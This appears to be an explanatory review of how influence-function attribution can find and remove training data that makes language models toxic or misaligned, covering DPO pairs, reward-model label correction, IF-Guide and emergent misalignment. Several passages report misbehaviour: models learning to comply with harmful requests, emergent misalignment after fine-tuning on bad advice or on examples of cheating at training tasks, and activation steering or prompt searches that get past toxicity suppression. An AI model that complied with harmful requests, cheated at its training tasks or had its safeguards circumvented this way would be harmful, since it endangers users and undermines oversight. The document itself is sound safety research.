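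L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response gets a much higher reward. These scores estimate how a pair changes the reward model, but not how PPO turns that change into behaviour.

DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly, so no such gap arises. Its loss is −log σ(Δ), where

Δ = β [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]

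Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. The margin Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out the gradient that enters the influence score:

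∇L = −β (1 − σ(Δ)) (∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x))

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is close to zero for pairs the model already separates by a wide margin, so those pairs have little influence. The subtraction cancels what the two responses in a pair share.

Li and colleagues also use pairs in their query set, each made up of the model's responses to an evaluation prompt before and after the training stage. The target is therefore the change that the stage produced, whether good or bad. The scores have this meaning only if the later response is treated as the preferred one. The paper lists the two in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign of every score if taken literally.

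DataInf works best with LoRA, but Li and colleagues had trained all the parameters, so they approximated the change in each layer's weights with a rank-4 LoRA matrix before computing the scores. It is unclear how much of the original change a matrix of such low rank preserves.

### What the contribution score measures

Let I(z) be the influence score of example z on the query loss. Li and colleagues reverse its sign and divide by the largest absolute score in the dataset:

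contribution(z) = −I(z) / maxⱼ |I(zⱼ)|

The resulting score lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means that more weight on the example would lower the query loss and push the model further in the direction it moved during training. The candidates for removal are therefore the examples with high scores for bias, which got worse, and those with strongly negative scores for ethics, which improved.

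Li and colleagues also average the contributions over all examples to get one overall score for each training stage, model and trust metric. This average is hard to interpret because one extreme example sets the scale. Suppose 1,000 examples each have a raw contribution of 1, which gives an overall score of 1. If one example's contribution rises to 100, the total contribution goes up by about 10%, but the overall score falls to 0.011.

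Li and colleagues recognise that a low average can come from a few dominant examples, but they argue that the overall scores match the observed changes in trust metrics, which supports the method. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the fall in truthfulness, yet its overall score for truthfulness on Pythia-6.9B was only 0.021. A low average could also mean that large positive and negative contributions cancel.

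The averages are also hard to compare between stages or models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that an influence score describes small changes around one particular checkpoint, so scores from different checkpoints measure different things. A developer choosing examples to remove needs their ranking within one stage of one model. Neither problem affects that ranking, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged.

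The theoretical case for the ranking is weaker than Li and colleagues claim. They state that their losses are all convex, which would make DataInf theoretically sound. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The preference loss is convex in the difference between the two rewards, but the influence formula needs convexity in the model's parameters. For example, the reward difference in a tiny network could be the product of two weights. When both weights are 2, or both are −2, the product is 4 and the loss is about 0.02. Halfway between those points, both weights are 0 and the loss is 0.69, so the loss is not convex in the weights.

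The evidence for the ranking therefore has to come from experiments. Li and colleagues picked training examples that they judged likely to be harmful and found that the scores mostly matched their judgment. This is a weak test, because it doesn't show what the highest-scoring examples are like. The researchers suggest removing the examples that most reduce trustworthiness, but neither the paper nor its appendices report retraining a model on the remaining data.

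### Correcting the data for a reward model

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, retrained only reward models. They took 15,000 pairs from the HH dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on this data and used influence scores to look for the flipped pairs.

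For length bias, the target was the loss on 2,629 held-out pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. A flipped pair ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for rankings based on the reward model's uncertainty or internal activations. For sycophancy, the figure was 71%. When the target instead used pairs in which people had preferred the longer response, the length-bias figure fell to 20%, much worse than guessing. The method works best when the developer already knows which bias to look for.

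It also found doubtful labels in the original HH data. Annotators who couldn't see the original labels disagreed with them on 47 of the 100 pairs that scored as most harmful for length bias, and on 13 of 100 random pairs. For sycophancy, they disagreed on 55 of the most harmful pairs and 33 of the random ones.

Min and colleagues tested a repair by flipping the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and retraining. The table shows the largest correction, in which they flipped 1.5 times as many labels as they had corrupted.

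| Held-out pairs | Corrupted data | After correction | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter response preferred | 49.9% | 64.1% | 58.5% |
| Longer response preferred | 44.9% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Less sycophantic response preferred | 55.6% | 71.9% | 62.6% |
| More sycophantic response preferred | 74.0% | 68.0% | 74.0% |

In the length experiment, overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, rose only from 47% to 49%, about what guessing would achieve. The correction seems mainly to have shifted the reward model's preference toward short responses. For sycophancy, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, slightly above the 68% for the original data, but the test had only 321 pairs. In both experiments, the pairs that showed the large gains were also the ones that defined the target, and neither experiment included random flips for comparison.

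Influence scores can also help correct how a labeller weighs different qualities of a response. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert who labelled 8,218. Both judged responses by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. The researchers scored the non-expert's labels by their effect on the loss on the expert's pairs, then fitted new weights that separated helpful labels from harmful ones. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8% from about 73%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Real labellers would be harder to correct, because they may also disagree about how correct or coherent a response is.

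Removing pairs had less effect when Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested it in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, without the posts being summarized. Removing the 10% of pairs scored as most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Gradient similarity was about as good as random selection at finding harmful pairs, but better than the influence function at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that the influence function rated most helpful reduced it to about 56%.

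Neither team used its improved reward model to train a chat model, so these experiments don't show whether the corrections would make a chat model more trustworthy.

### Removing pairs before DPO

Zhang and colleagues retrained language models with DPO and found that preference pairs with medium influence scores were better to keep than those with the highest scores. They scored 5,000 pairs by how well their gradients matched those of a validation set, then continued training on the lowest, middle or highest third. The lowest third raised the loss on new pairs. The highest third lowered it at first, but the model then overfitted. Only the middle third lowered it steadily. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the validation pairs being an imperfect sample of what people want.

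They therefore kept pairs with middling scores. Computing exact scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model, so they used two substitutes that took five minutes and needed no gradients. One was the margin Δ, and the other was the difference in loss between the model and a copy trained on the validation pairs. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the selected 64% of pairs beat its supervised fine-tuned version in 87% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality. It won 78% when trained on all the pairs and 76% when trained on a random 64%. The selected pairs also differed between models, especially between model families, so a dataset filtered for one model may not suit another.

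The most direct evidence about a trust metric comes from Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 7B. During DPO, the model learned to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The DPO data contained 378,341 pairs. To build them, the developers collected responses from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and paired the best-rated response with another chosen at random.

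The researchers removed the top-ranked pairs, repeated DPO from the same starting point, and sampled 100 responses to each of 120 test prompts. They computed the influence scores with LESS, a gradient-similarity method they adapted to the DPO loss. They compared LESS with a probe, which ranked pairs by the difference in the model's activations between the two responses, and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.6% when no pairs were removed.

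| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Influence scores (LESS) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Activation probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Removing less than 1% of the data by influence score halved the rate of harmful responses, while random removal had little effect. But removing data by toxicity rating worked about as well, and the influence scores lost most of their advantage when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. The researchers suggest that gradient comparisons become noisy for pairs less similar to the target behaviour. Small differences between methods probably mean little, since the random-removal results vary by 1.5 points with no clear trend.

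In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. This explains why a toxicity rating could find them. Swapping the two responses, so that the model learned to prefer the refusal, was therefore another possible repair. Swapping 30,000 pairs reduced the rate to 1.7% with the probe's ranking and 2.5% with influence scores. Swapping random pairs also reduced it, to 5.0%.

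Some of the 20 source models supplied far more than their share of the top-ranked pairs. When the researchers removed every pair from the four most over-represented models, the rate fell to 3.3% with the influence ranking and 2.3% with the probe. It fell to 1.2% when they picked the four models using a variant of the probe that compared each pair with 150 separate examples of the behaviour instead of their average.

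## Does removing the highest-ranked text make a language model less toxic?

Preference training starts from a model that has already learned toxic language during pretraining. Coalson and colleagues tried to prevent this by scoring pretraining text for its effect on toxicity and retraining the model from scratch. Deleting the highest-scoring text did little to reduce toxicity. They then changed how they scored the text and what they did with it. The resulting method, IF-Guide, reduced measured toxicity by a factor of 4 to 5.5, but the larger models became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

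### Measuring toxicity and fluency

For each of up to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the researchers sampled 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, rated each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity, the metric Li and colleagues used, is the average of each prompt's highest rating. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation rated 0.5 or higher.

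Both metrics depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical continuation. If every continuation had a 3% chance of being rated toxic, the toxicity probability would be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. Both metrics also rise with the number of continuations, so these figures are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who drew five per prompt.

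To assess fluency, they measured perplexity on ten million tokens of unseen web text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They also measured accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage. They removed toxic passages from both tests so that a model would not score worse for failing to predict toxic text.

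### Deleting whole documents

In their first experiment, Coalson and colleagues followed the standard procedure. They trained Pythia-160M on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and used EK-FAC to score every training example by its influence on toxic completions. They then deleted between 1% and 50% of the examples, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrained the model from scratch.

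Deleting up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity got 21% worse and LAMBADA accuracy fell by 13%. The researchers conclude that the scores led them to delete the wrong examples, many of which mattered for fluency. They report no random-removal control, so it is unclear how much of the fluency loss came from deleting those examples rather than from having half as much text.

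### Scoring tokens

Plain influence scores partly measure fluency, so IF-Guide subtracts the average gradient of non-toxic completions from that of toxic ones. Sorting the completions with Detoxify gave about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 non-toxic examples. A query set of 10,000 worked almost as well, but with 1,000 examples, the expected maximum toxicity of a retrained Pythia-410M was 0.24 instead of 0.14.

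The next fault was that each score covered 2,048 tokens of text, most of it usually harmless even when a few sentences were toxic. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient splits the same way, and each token can have its own score:

S(i, j) = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i, j)

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and non-toxic completions, and L(i, j) is the loss on token j of document i, given the tokens before it. Suppose 20 tokens in a document score +5 each and the other 2,028 score −0.05 each. The total is 100 − 101.4 = −1.4, so the document would seem harmless in a ranking of documents, but the 20 tokens would still stand out in a ranking of tokens.

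Later work supports the change. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented facts, so the documents that taught each fact were known. The evidence for a fact was usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the document diluted it. In one example, the standard loss ranked a relevant document 582nd out of 1,000. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering tokens damaged other abilities less than filtering documents did, although they chose the tokens with a classifier rather than attribution.

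Even when the score is split by token, tokens that the model already predicts confidently get low scores however relevant they are, because the gradient of the standard loss is close to zero for them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* removes this effect by replacing the standard loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the token. IF-Guide uses the standard loss, so it may miss tokens such as the second half of a familiar insult.

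### Selecting tokens

Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens did not work in preliminary experiments. Earlier research had found that documents with only a few scattered high scores were often irrelevant to the behaviour in question, so Coalson and colleagues ranked the documents first. They called a token high-scoring if it was in the top 1% of the corpus. For each document, they counted these tokens and added up their scores, rescaled both numbers to lie between 0 and 1, and took the harmonic mean:

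rank = 2sf/(s + f)

where s is the rescaled count and f is the rescaled sum. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. With s = 0.1 and f = 0.9 it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. A document with one extreme score therefore ranks below a document with many moderately high ones.

They worked down this ranking, selecting each high-scoring token and one neighbour on each side, because toxicity usually spans several words. They stopped at 2% of the corpus, or 20 million tokens, to limit the damage to fluency. The top 1% contains only 10 million tokens, so at least half of the selected tokens were included only because they were next to a high-scoring one.

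The table shows how these choices and the strength of the penalty described below affected Pythia-410M's toxicity probability, which was 57.5% after ordinary training.

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on each side | 43% (none) | 8.5% (one) | 45% (two) |
| Definition of high-scoring | 18% (top 5%) | 8.5% (top 1%) | 15% (top 0.5%) |
| Share of corpus selected | 28% (0.5%) | 8.5% (2%) | 6% (2.5%) |
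| Penalty strength | 26% (0) | 8.5% (1) | Over 80% (above 1) |

The method is very sensitive to some of these settings. Adding a second neighbour on each side eliminated the benefit of adding the first. The researchers suggest that the wider window included too much harmless text. It also left less room for high-scoring tokens, since the limit stayed at 20 million. Selecting 2.5% of the corpus instead of 2% lowered toxicity slightly further but raised perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3.

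The figures for the chosen settings match the main results for Pythia-410M, which suggests that the researchers tuned the method on the same prompts they used for the final evaluation. If so, the result for this model would somewhat overstate the method's effect. The method reduced toxicity at least as much in the other three models they trained from scratch, so tuning is unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

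Some of the selected text still looks irrelevant. Coalson and colleagues occasionally found high-scoring documents that were mostly repeated tokens, and they could not explain why. Sindlinger and colleagues warn more generally that influence functions can misidentify the data behind a behaviour and lead developers to remove harmless text.

### Penalising the selected tokens

The last change was to train the model to avoid the selected tokens instead of deleting them. If T is the set of selected tokens in a document, the loss on that document is

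L = −Σ(j not in T) log p(xⱼ) + λ Σ(j in T) log p(xⱼ)

where p(xⱼ) is the probability the model gives to token j after reading the tokens before it. The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of the selected tokens. With λ = 0, the model still reads those tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives each selected token a weight of −1 in place of the usual 1. The extra computation is negligible, because training already calculates all these probabilities.

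When λ was above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly. The formula suggests why. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing its loss by making a selected token less likely. The slope also gets steeper as the token becomes less likely. A model computes a raw score for every token and converts these scores into probabilities, and the slope of log p with respect to a token's own raw score is 1 − p.

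Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used a gentler penalty in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. The penalty is −log(1 − p), whose slope is p, so it weakens as the token becomes less likely. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. They used a classifier to choose the risky sentences, then either penalised the model for predicting those sentences or did not train it to predict them. Compared with a model trained normally on the same documents, both versions produced less toxic text, and their internal activations better distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones.

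These results are more reliable than those for IF-Guide in two respects. Wang and colleagues ran every method three times, and they judged the output with a different classifier from the one that chose the sentences. They penalised only sentences that the classifier rated above 0.99, because they found that penalising doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. Even then, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was higher with the penalty (17.9) than when they left the risky tokens out of the loss (17.1).

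### Results for models trained from scratch

Coalson and colleagues compared IF-Guide with four other methods. A word filter and a classifier filter replaced flagged training examples with clean text. DPO fine-tuned the finished model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic responses. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) left the model unchanged and used a second model to steer it away from toxic tokens as it generated text. The table gives expected maximum toxicity and perplexity (lower is better for both) and LAMBADA accuracy for two models with about a billion parameters each.

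| Method | Pythia-1B toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 18.74 | 50.9% | 0.584 | 17.83 | 50.7% |
| Word filter | 0.458 | 18.48 | 49.8% | 0.440 | 17.75 | 49.8% |
| Classifier filter | 0.375 | 18.58 | 49.1% | 0.371 | 17.74 | 49.5% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 19.14 | 54.4% | 0.481 | 17.99 | 52.7% |
| RAD | 0.162 | – | 52.2% | 0.162 | – | 51.8% |
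| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.22 | 46.4% | 0.127 | 23.01 | 44.5% |

IF-Guide gave the lowest toxicity on both Pythia-1B and Llama. It reduced Pythia-1B's toxicity probability from 59.1% to 6.5%. Combining IF-Guide with RAD lowered expected maximum toxicity further, to 0.038 for Pythia-1B and 0.042 for Llama.

IF-Guide made the larger models substantially less fluent. Perplexity rose by 19% for Pythia-1B and by 29% for Llama, while neither filter raised it. After IF-Guide, Pythia-1B predicted web text less well than an ordinary Pythia-410M, which has less than half as many parameters and a perplexity of 20.80. The smaller models lost less fluency, with perplexity rising by 4% for Pythia-160M and 5% for Pythia-410M.

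Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger models' losses to a shortage of training data, since one billion tokens is about a twentieth of the amount that would make the best use of the computation. They expect the losses to shrink with more data but did not test this by training on a larger corpus.

### How much comes from better selection

IF-Guide differs from a classifier filter in how it chooses text and what it does with that text. The researchers tested these differences separately by retraining Pythia-410M with different combinations of selection method and treatment.

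| How they chose the text | What they did with it | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 0.571 | 20.80 | 47.6% |
| Classifier | Replaced it | 0.356 | 20.60 | 46.4% |
| Classifier | Penalised it | 0.272 | 88.43 | 16.9% |
| Plain influence scores | Penalised it | 0.445 | 21.04 | 48.1% |
| IF-Guide | Left it out of the loss | 0.301 | 20.78 | 48.2% |
| IF-Guide | Penalised it | 0.135 | 21.88 | 46.2% |

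The full method's toxicity was 0.221 lower than the classifier filter's. About a quarter of that difference (0.055) came from leaving IF-Guide's tokens out of the loss, and the rest came from penalising them. But the penalty only worked well with IF-Guide's selection. Penalising tokens with high plain influence scores reduced toxicity less than the classifier filter did. Penalising whole passages that the classifier had flagged ruined the model, probably because those passages contained so many ordinary words.

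Leaving the selected tokens out of the loss nearly halved toxicity with no measurable loss of fluency. For a developer who cares about general performance, this may be a better choice than the full method. It is also the strongest evidence in the paper that attribution can find toxic text worth removing, although its advantage over the classifier filter is modest and based on one training run per method. The two methods also changed different amounts of text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from better selection.

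The paper has no equivalent of the random-removal control, because none of the combinations used randomly chosen tokens. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes one for a small corpus in which a classifier labelled 3.4% of sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly reduced its performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance by about the same amount but did not reduce bias as much. The choice of text can therefore matter more than the amount removed, but in this case developers could find the toxic text with a classifier, without attribution.

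### How reliable the toxicity scores are

IF-Guide used Detoxify both to choose its toxic queries and to score the retrained models, so part of the improvement could be specific to what that classifier labels as toxic. The classifier filter also used Detoxify, so this overlap doesn't explain why IF-Guide did better than the filter.

Coalson and colleagues also rated the same continuations with a second classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotypes expressed in polite language. By this measure, IF-Guide reduced the expected maximum toxicity of Pythia-1B from 0.548 to 0.245, compared with 0.404 for the classifier filter and 0.286 for RAD. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but IF-Guide reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.2 instead of 5. Implicit toxicity may be harder to remove, or the original figure may overstate the improvement.

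The choice of prompts also favoured IF-Guide. Its query set and the main test used separate prompts from the same dataset, RealToxicityPrompts. RAD did better on two other benchmarks, both of which consist almost entirely of non-toxic prompts. On AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, IF-Guide lowered Pythia-1B's expected maximum toxicity from 0.486 to 0.130, while RAD lowered it to 0.106. On BOLD, which tests for demographic bias, IF-Guide lowered it from 0.246 to 0.094 and RAD to 0.034. RAD was also better on the non-toxic half of RealToxicityPrompts, and IF-Guide's advantage was on prompts that were already toxic.

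The experiments relied on automatic ratings throughout. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that such ratings differ from human judgements, and that a classifier's biases can carry over into the model it helps to detoxify. When automatic scores are already very low, it is unclear whether reducing them further makes the text less toxic to a human reader.

Coalson and colleagues trained each model only once and report no error bars, because repeating the runs would have taken too much computation. The overall reduction in toxicity is too large and too consistent across models to be noise. Smaller differences, such as the one between IF-Guide and RAD on Pythia-410M (0.135 and 0.140), cannot be distinguished from noise.

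### Applying the method to a trained model

IF-Guide reduces fluency much less when a developer applies it after pretraining. Coalson and colleagues continued training pretrained models on up to 800 million tokens with the penalised loss. Expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 3 to 5.7, about as much as when they trained from scratch. Perplexity rose by at most 6.5% and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. About 400 million tokens were enough for a large reduction in toxicity.

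In these experiments, the largest reductions were in Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B, which were too large for the researchers to train from scratch. Their developers had pretrained them on a different corpus, the Pile, whereas the penalised tokens came from OpenWebText, so those tokens were not the ones that had originally taught the models toxic language. The result shows that attribution can find good negative examples for further training, which is useful, but it does not show that attribution found and removed the cause of the toxicity.

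### Toxicity inside the retrained model

Coalson and colleagues argue that IF-Guide prevents a model from learning toxic concepts, whereas DPO only hides them. They took 426 prompts that an ordinary Pythia-1B would continue with a toxic token and used the activations at each layer to estimate which token each model was about to predict. The probability of a toxic token began to rise at around layer 10 in the ordinary and DPO models, but did not exceed 0.4% at any layer in the IF-Guide model.

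Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, then added multiples of this difference to the activations as the model generated text. Adding it to the ordinary model made the output more toxic, as expected. Adding it to the IF-Guide model had no effect, but subtracting it raised both toxicity metrics to their maximum of 1. The IF-Guide model had evidently learned a feature that suppresses toxic tokens, and reversing this feature made the model produce them. Someone with access to the model's parameters might be able to do the same.

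The suppression did offer some protection against attacks through the prompt. An algorithm searched for token strings that would make Pythia-410M produce a given toxic completion. It succeeded on about 40% of 100 prompts for the ordinary and DPO models, and on 22% for the IF-Guide model.

Developers may want a model to recognise toxic text even if it never writes any. In a small test, Coalson and colleagues asked two versions of Pythia-2.8B to label 200 texts. The ordinary version correctly labelled 87.5% of toxic texts and 27% of non-toxic ones, and the IF-Guide version 76.7% and 34%. Both versions' averages across the two kinds of text were only slightly better than guessing, so the test is weak evidence of how IF-Guide affects this ability. Some exposure to toxic text may also be useful. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models pretrained on more of it wrote more toxic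 text at first but were easier to detoxify afterwards, up to a point. This is a reason to keep toxic documents as context or rewrite them, as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) does, rather than delete them outright.

### The cost of scoring

Scoring the corpus and selecting tokens took about 12% of the project's 1,400 GPU-hours, while training the models took 74%. A developer can reuse the selected tokens for other models and score only new text as the corpus grows.

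Scores from a different model worked nearly as well as a model's own. Across all pairings of the four models, using another model's scores changed expected maximum toxicity by at most 0.044, and the smallest model's scores were often as good as the largest's. Any two models agreed on only about 45% of the tokens to select, but random selections of the same size would share about 2%, so the scores reflect something common to all four models. The similar results despite this limited overlap suggest that many different sets of tokens would work about as well, and that no single set is responsible for the toxicity.

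At Pythia-160M's rate of 7.5 hours per billion tokens, scoring a corpus of ten trillion tokens would take about 75,000 GPU-hours, which a large developer could afford. But scores from such a small model may not work well for a very large one. Coalson and colleagues consider their method not yet practical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest difference in model size they tested was a factor of 12, when they used Pythia-1B's scores to fine-tune Pythia-12B.

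## Can attribution find the fine-tuning examples that make a model misaligned?

Nobody knows which passages of a web corpus make a model toxic, so researchers can judge a selection of passages only by its effect on a retrained model. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. It allows a cleaner test because researchers know which data is harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned on insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of models cheating at their training tasks.

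In these experiments the harmful source is known and the behaviour is easy to measure. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not cause comparable misalignment, so the bad content, not fine-tuning in general, must be responsible. The effect is also large. Paulo and colleagues used a judge model, which rated more than 95% of OLMo 3 7B's answers as aligned before fine-tuning and more than 40% as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

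It was less clear whether some bad examples contribute more than others. One theory is that models already learned to represent a harmful persona in earlier training, and that strengthening it is an easy way to get better at predicting bad advice. If so, advice that strongly evokes the persona might do more damage than advice that is merely poor.

### Ranking examples that are all harmful

Paulo and colleagues used three datasets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples. They did 12 runs for each filter, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. Their 44 test questions ranged from emergencies, such as a pan of burning oil, to what the model would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned models misbehaved most often on the emergencies, which resemble the training data most, but they also misbehaved on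 questions about their own views.

The table shows the results of removing a fifth of the career advice. WildGuard, the safety classifier, labelled every example as unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by the probabilities it assigned to those labels.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
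| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The attribution scores contain information that WildGuard's ratings lack. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples eliminated only about a ninth of the misalignment, a poor result for a developer who wants a safe model.

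Removing the least influential fifth of the examples made the model worse, even though every removed example was bad advice. Those examples had apparently been diluting the more damaging ones. A developer who deletes harmful text without knowing how much each example influences the model could therefore increase the harm.

The gap between removing the most and least influential examples also appeared with the other two datasets. It persisted when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, so shorter training does not explain it. Ranking examples by length or training loss had little or no predictive value.

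The same judge, Qwen 3 32B, rated both the answers used to compute the scores and the answers of the retrained models, so the scores could partly reflect that judge's biases. This is less of a concern because its ratings correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini.

### How few examples are enough

Training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset, which helps explain why removal achieved so little. After the researchers removed a fifth of the data, the remaining set was still 16 times the size of that subset.

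The choice of examples mattered much more in these small subsets. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose. Training once on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. But repeating the most influential 1% until the number of training steps matched a full run reproduced most of the original misalignment. Repeating the least influential 1% had almost no effect.

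These comparisons test the two ends of the ranking, so the researchers also trained separate models on each tenth of the data to test the middle. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential. The rate fell across the whole range, though not at every step. WildGuard's ranking showed a similar pattern, usually with smaller differences from one tenth to the next.

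Part of the difference comes from how well the examples teach bad advice. Models normally gave bad career advice about 95% of the time after fine-tuning, but this fell to slightly below 80% when the researchers trained only on the least influential 20% of examples. An example can therefore score low because it teaches the narrow task weakly, rather than because it teaches the task without causing wider harm. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants less misalignment, but it weakens the case that attribution has found what turns bad career advice into general misalignment.

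### What the influential examples have in common

The highest-ranked examples tend to be absurd. In one, the response advises a customer service representative to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In another, the response tells a paralegal who wants to move into software to learn outdated programming languages or get a certificate in typewriting. The lowest-ranked examples are often just unhelpful. In one, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced training in Scrum, a way of organising software projects, and the response recommends a beginners' course.

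Paulo and colleagues tried to turn this impression into a content filter. They asked a language model to rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influence scores correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence score. The researchers did not find a convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

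This result supports using attribution, since no description of the content worked as a substitute. It also makes the rankings hard to check, because a person reading the examples would not know which should rank highest.

### Whether the scores apply to other models

The researchers repeated the experiment on ten Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned. In each model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to a lower misalignment rate than removing the least influential fifth. In most, this gap was larger than the gap from WildGuard's ranking.

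The rankings of which examples mattered were only partly similar across models. On the car advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Random variation between runs explains only part of these differences, since runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

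Retraining gave more favourable results. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Using scores from a related model did not reliably help. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model, but produced only half the gap that the smaller model's own scores did.

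In Coalson and colleagues' toxicity experiments, by contrast, scores from another model worked nearly as well as a model's own. This may be because their text ranged from harmless to toxic, whereas every example here is harmful, so the scores have to capture finer differences.

### When good and bad advice are mixed

A developer does not need attribution for a dataset of only bad advice, because they could delete all of it. Such a dataset is also a difficult test for WildGuard, which is designed to separate safe from unsafe text. Paulo and colleagues also tested an equal mixture of good and bad advice, which gives a fairer comparison between WildGuard and EK-FAC influence scores.

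The main text says both that WildGuard changed the misalignment rate as much as EK-FAC and that EK-FAC filtered better. The appendix results roughly support both claims. When the researchers trained only on the fifth of the data that either method ranked safest, the model did not become misaligned. When they instead removed the fifth ranked most harmful, the misalignment rate was slightly lower with EK-FAC than with WildGuard.

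EK-FAC had this small advantage even though it made more mistakes. All the examples in WildGuard's top and bottom fifths were on the correct side, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's. Removing the top fifth therefore left 37.5% bad advice in the WildGuard dataset and about 38.5% in the EK-FAC dataset. The bad examples that EK-FAC removed must have been more damaging on average.

The difference was small, though, and WildGuard doesn't need a fine-tuned model or any gradients. Attribution adds little when a classifier can already recognise the harmful examples.

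### Targeting a trait instead of an answer

Kowal and colleagues also used half-benign mixtures, but they tested whether Concept Influence, which targets a trait's direction in the model's activations, ranks examples better than ordinary influence functions do. They also tested their two faster methods, which score training text by its activations alone.

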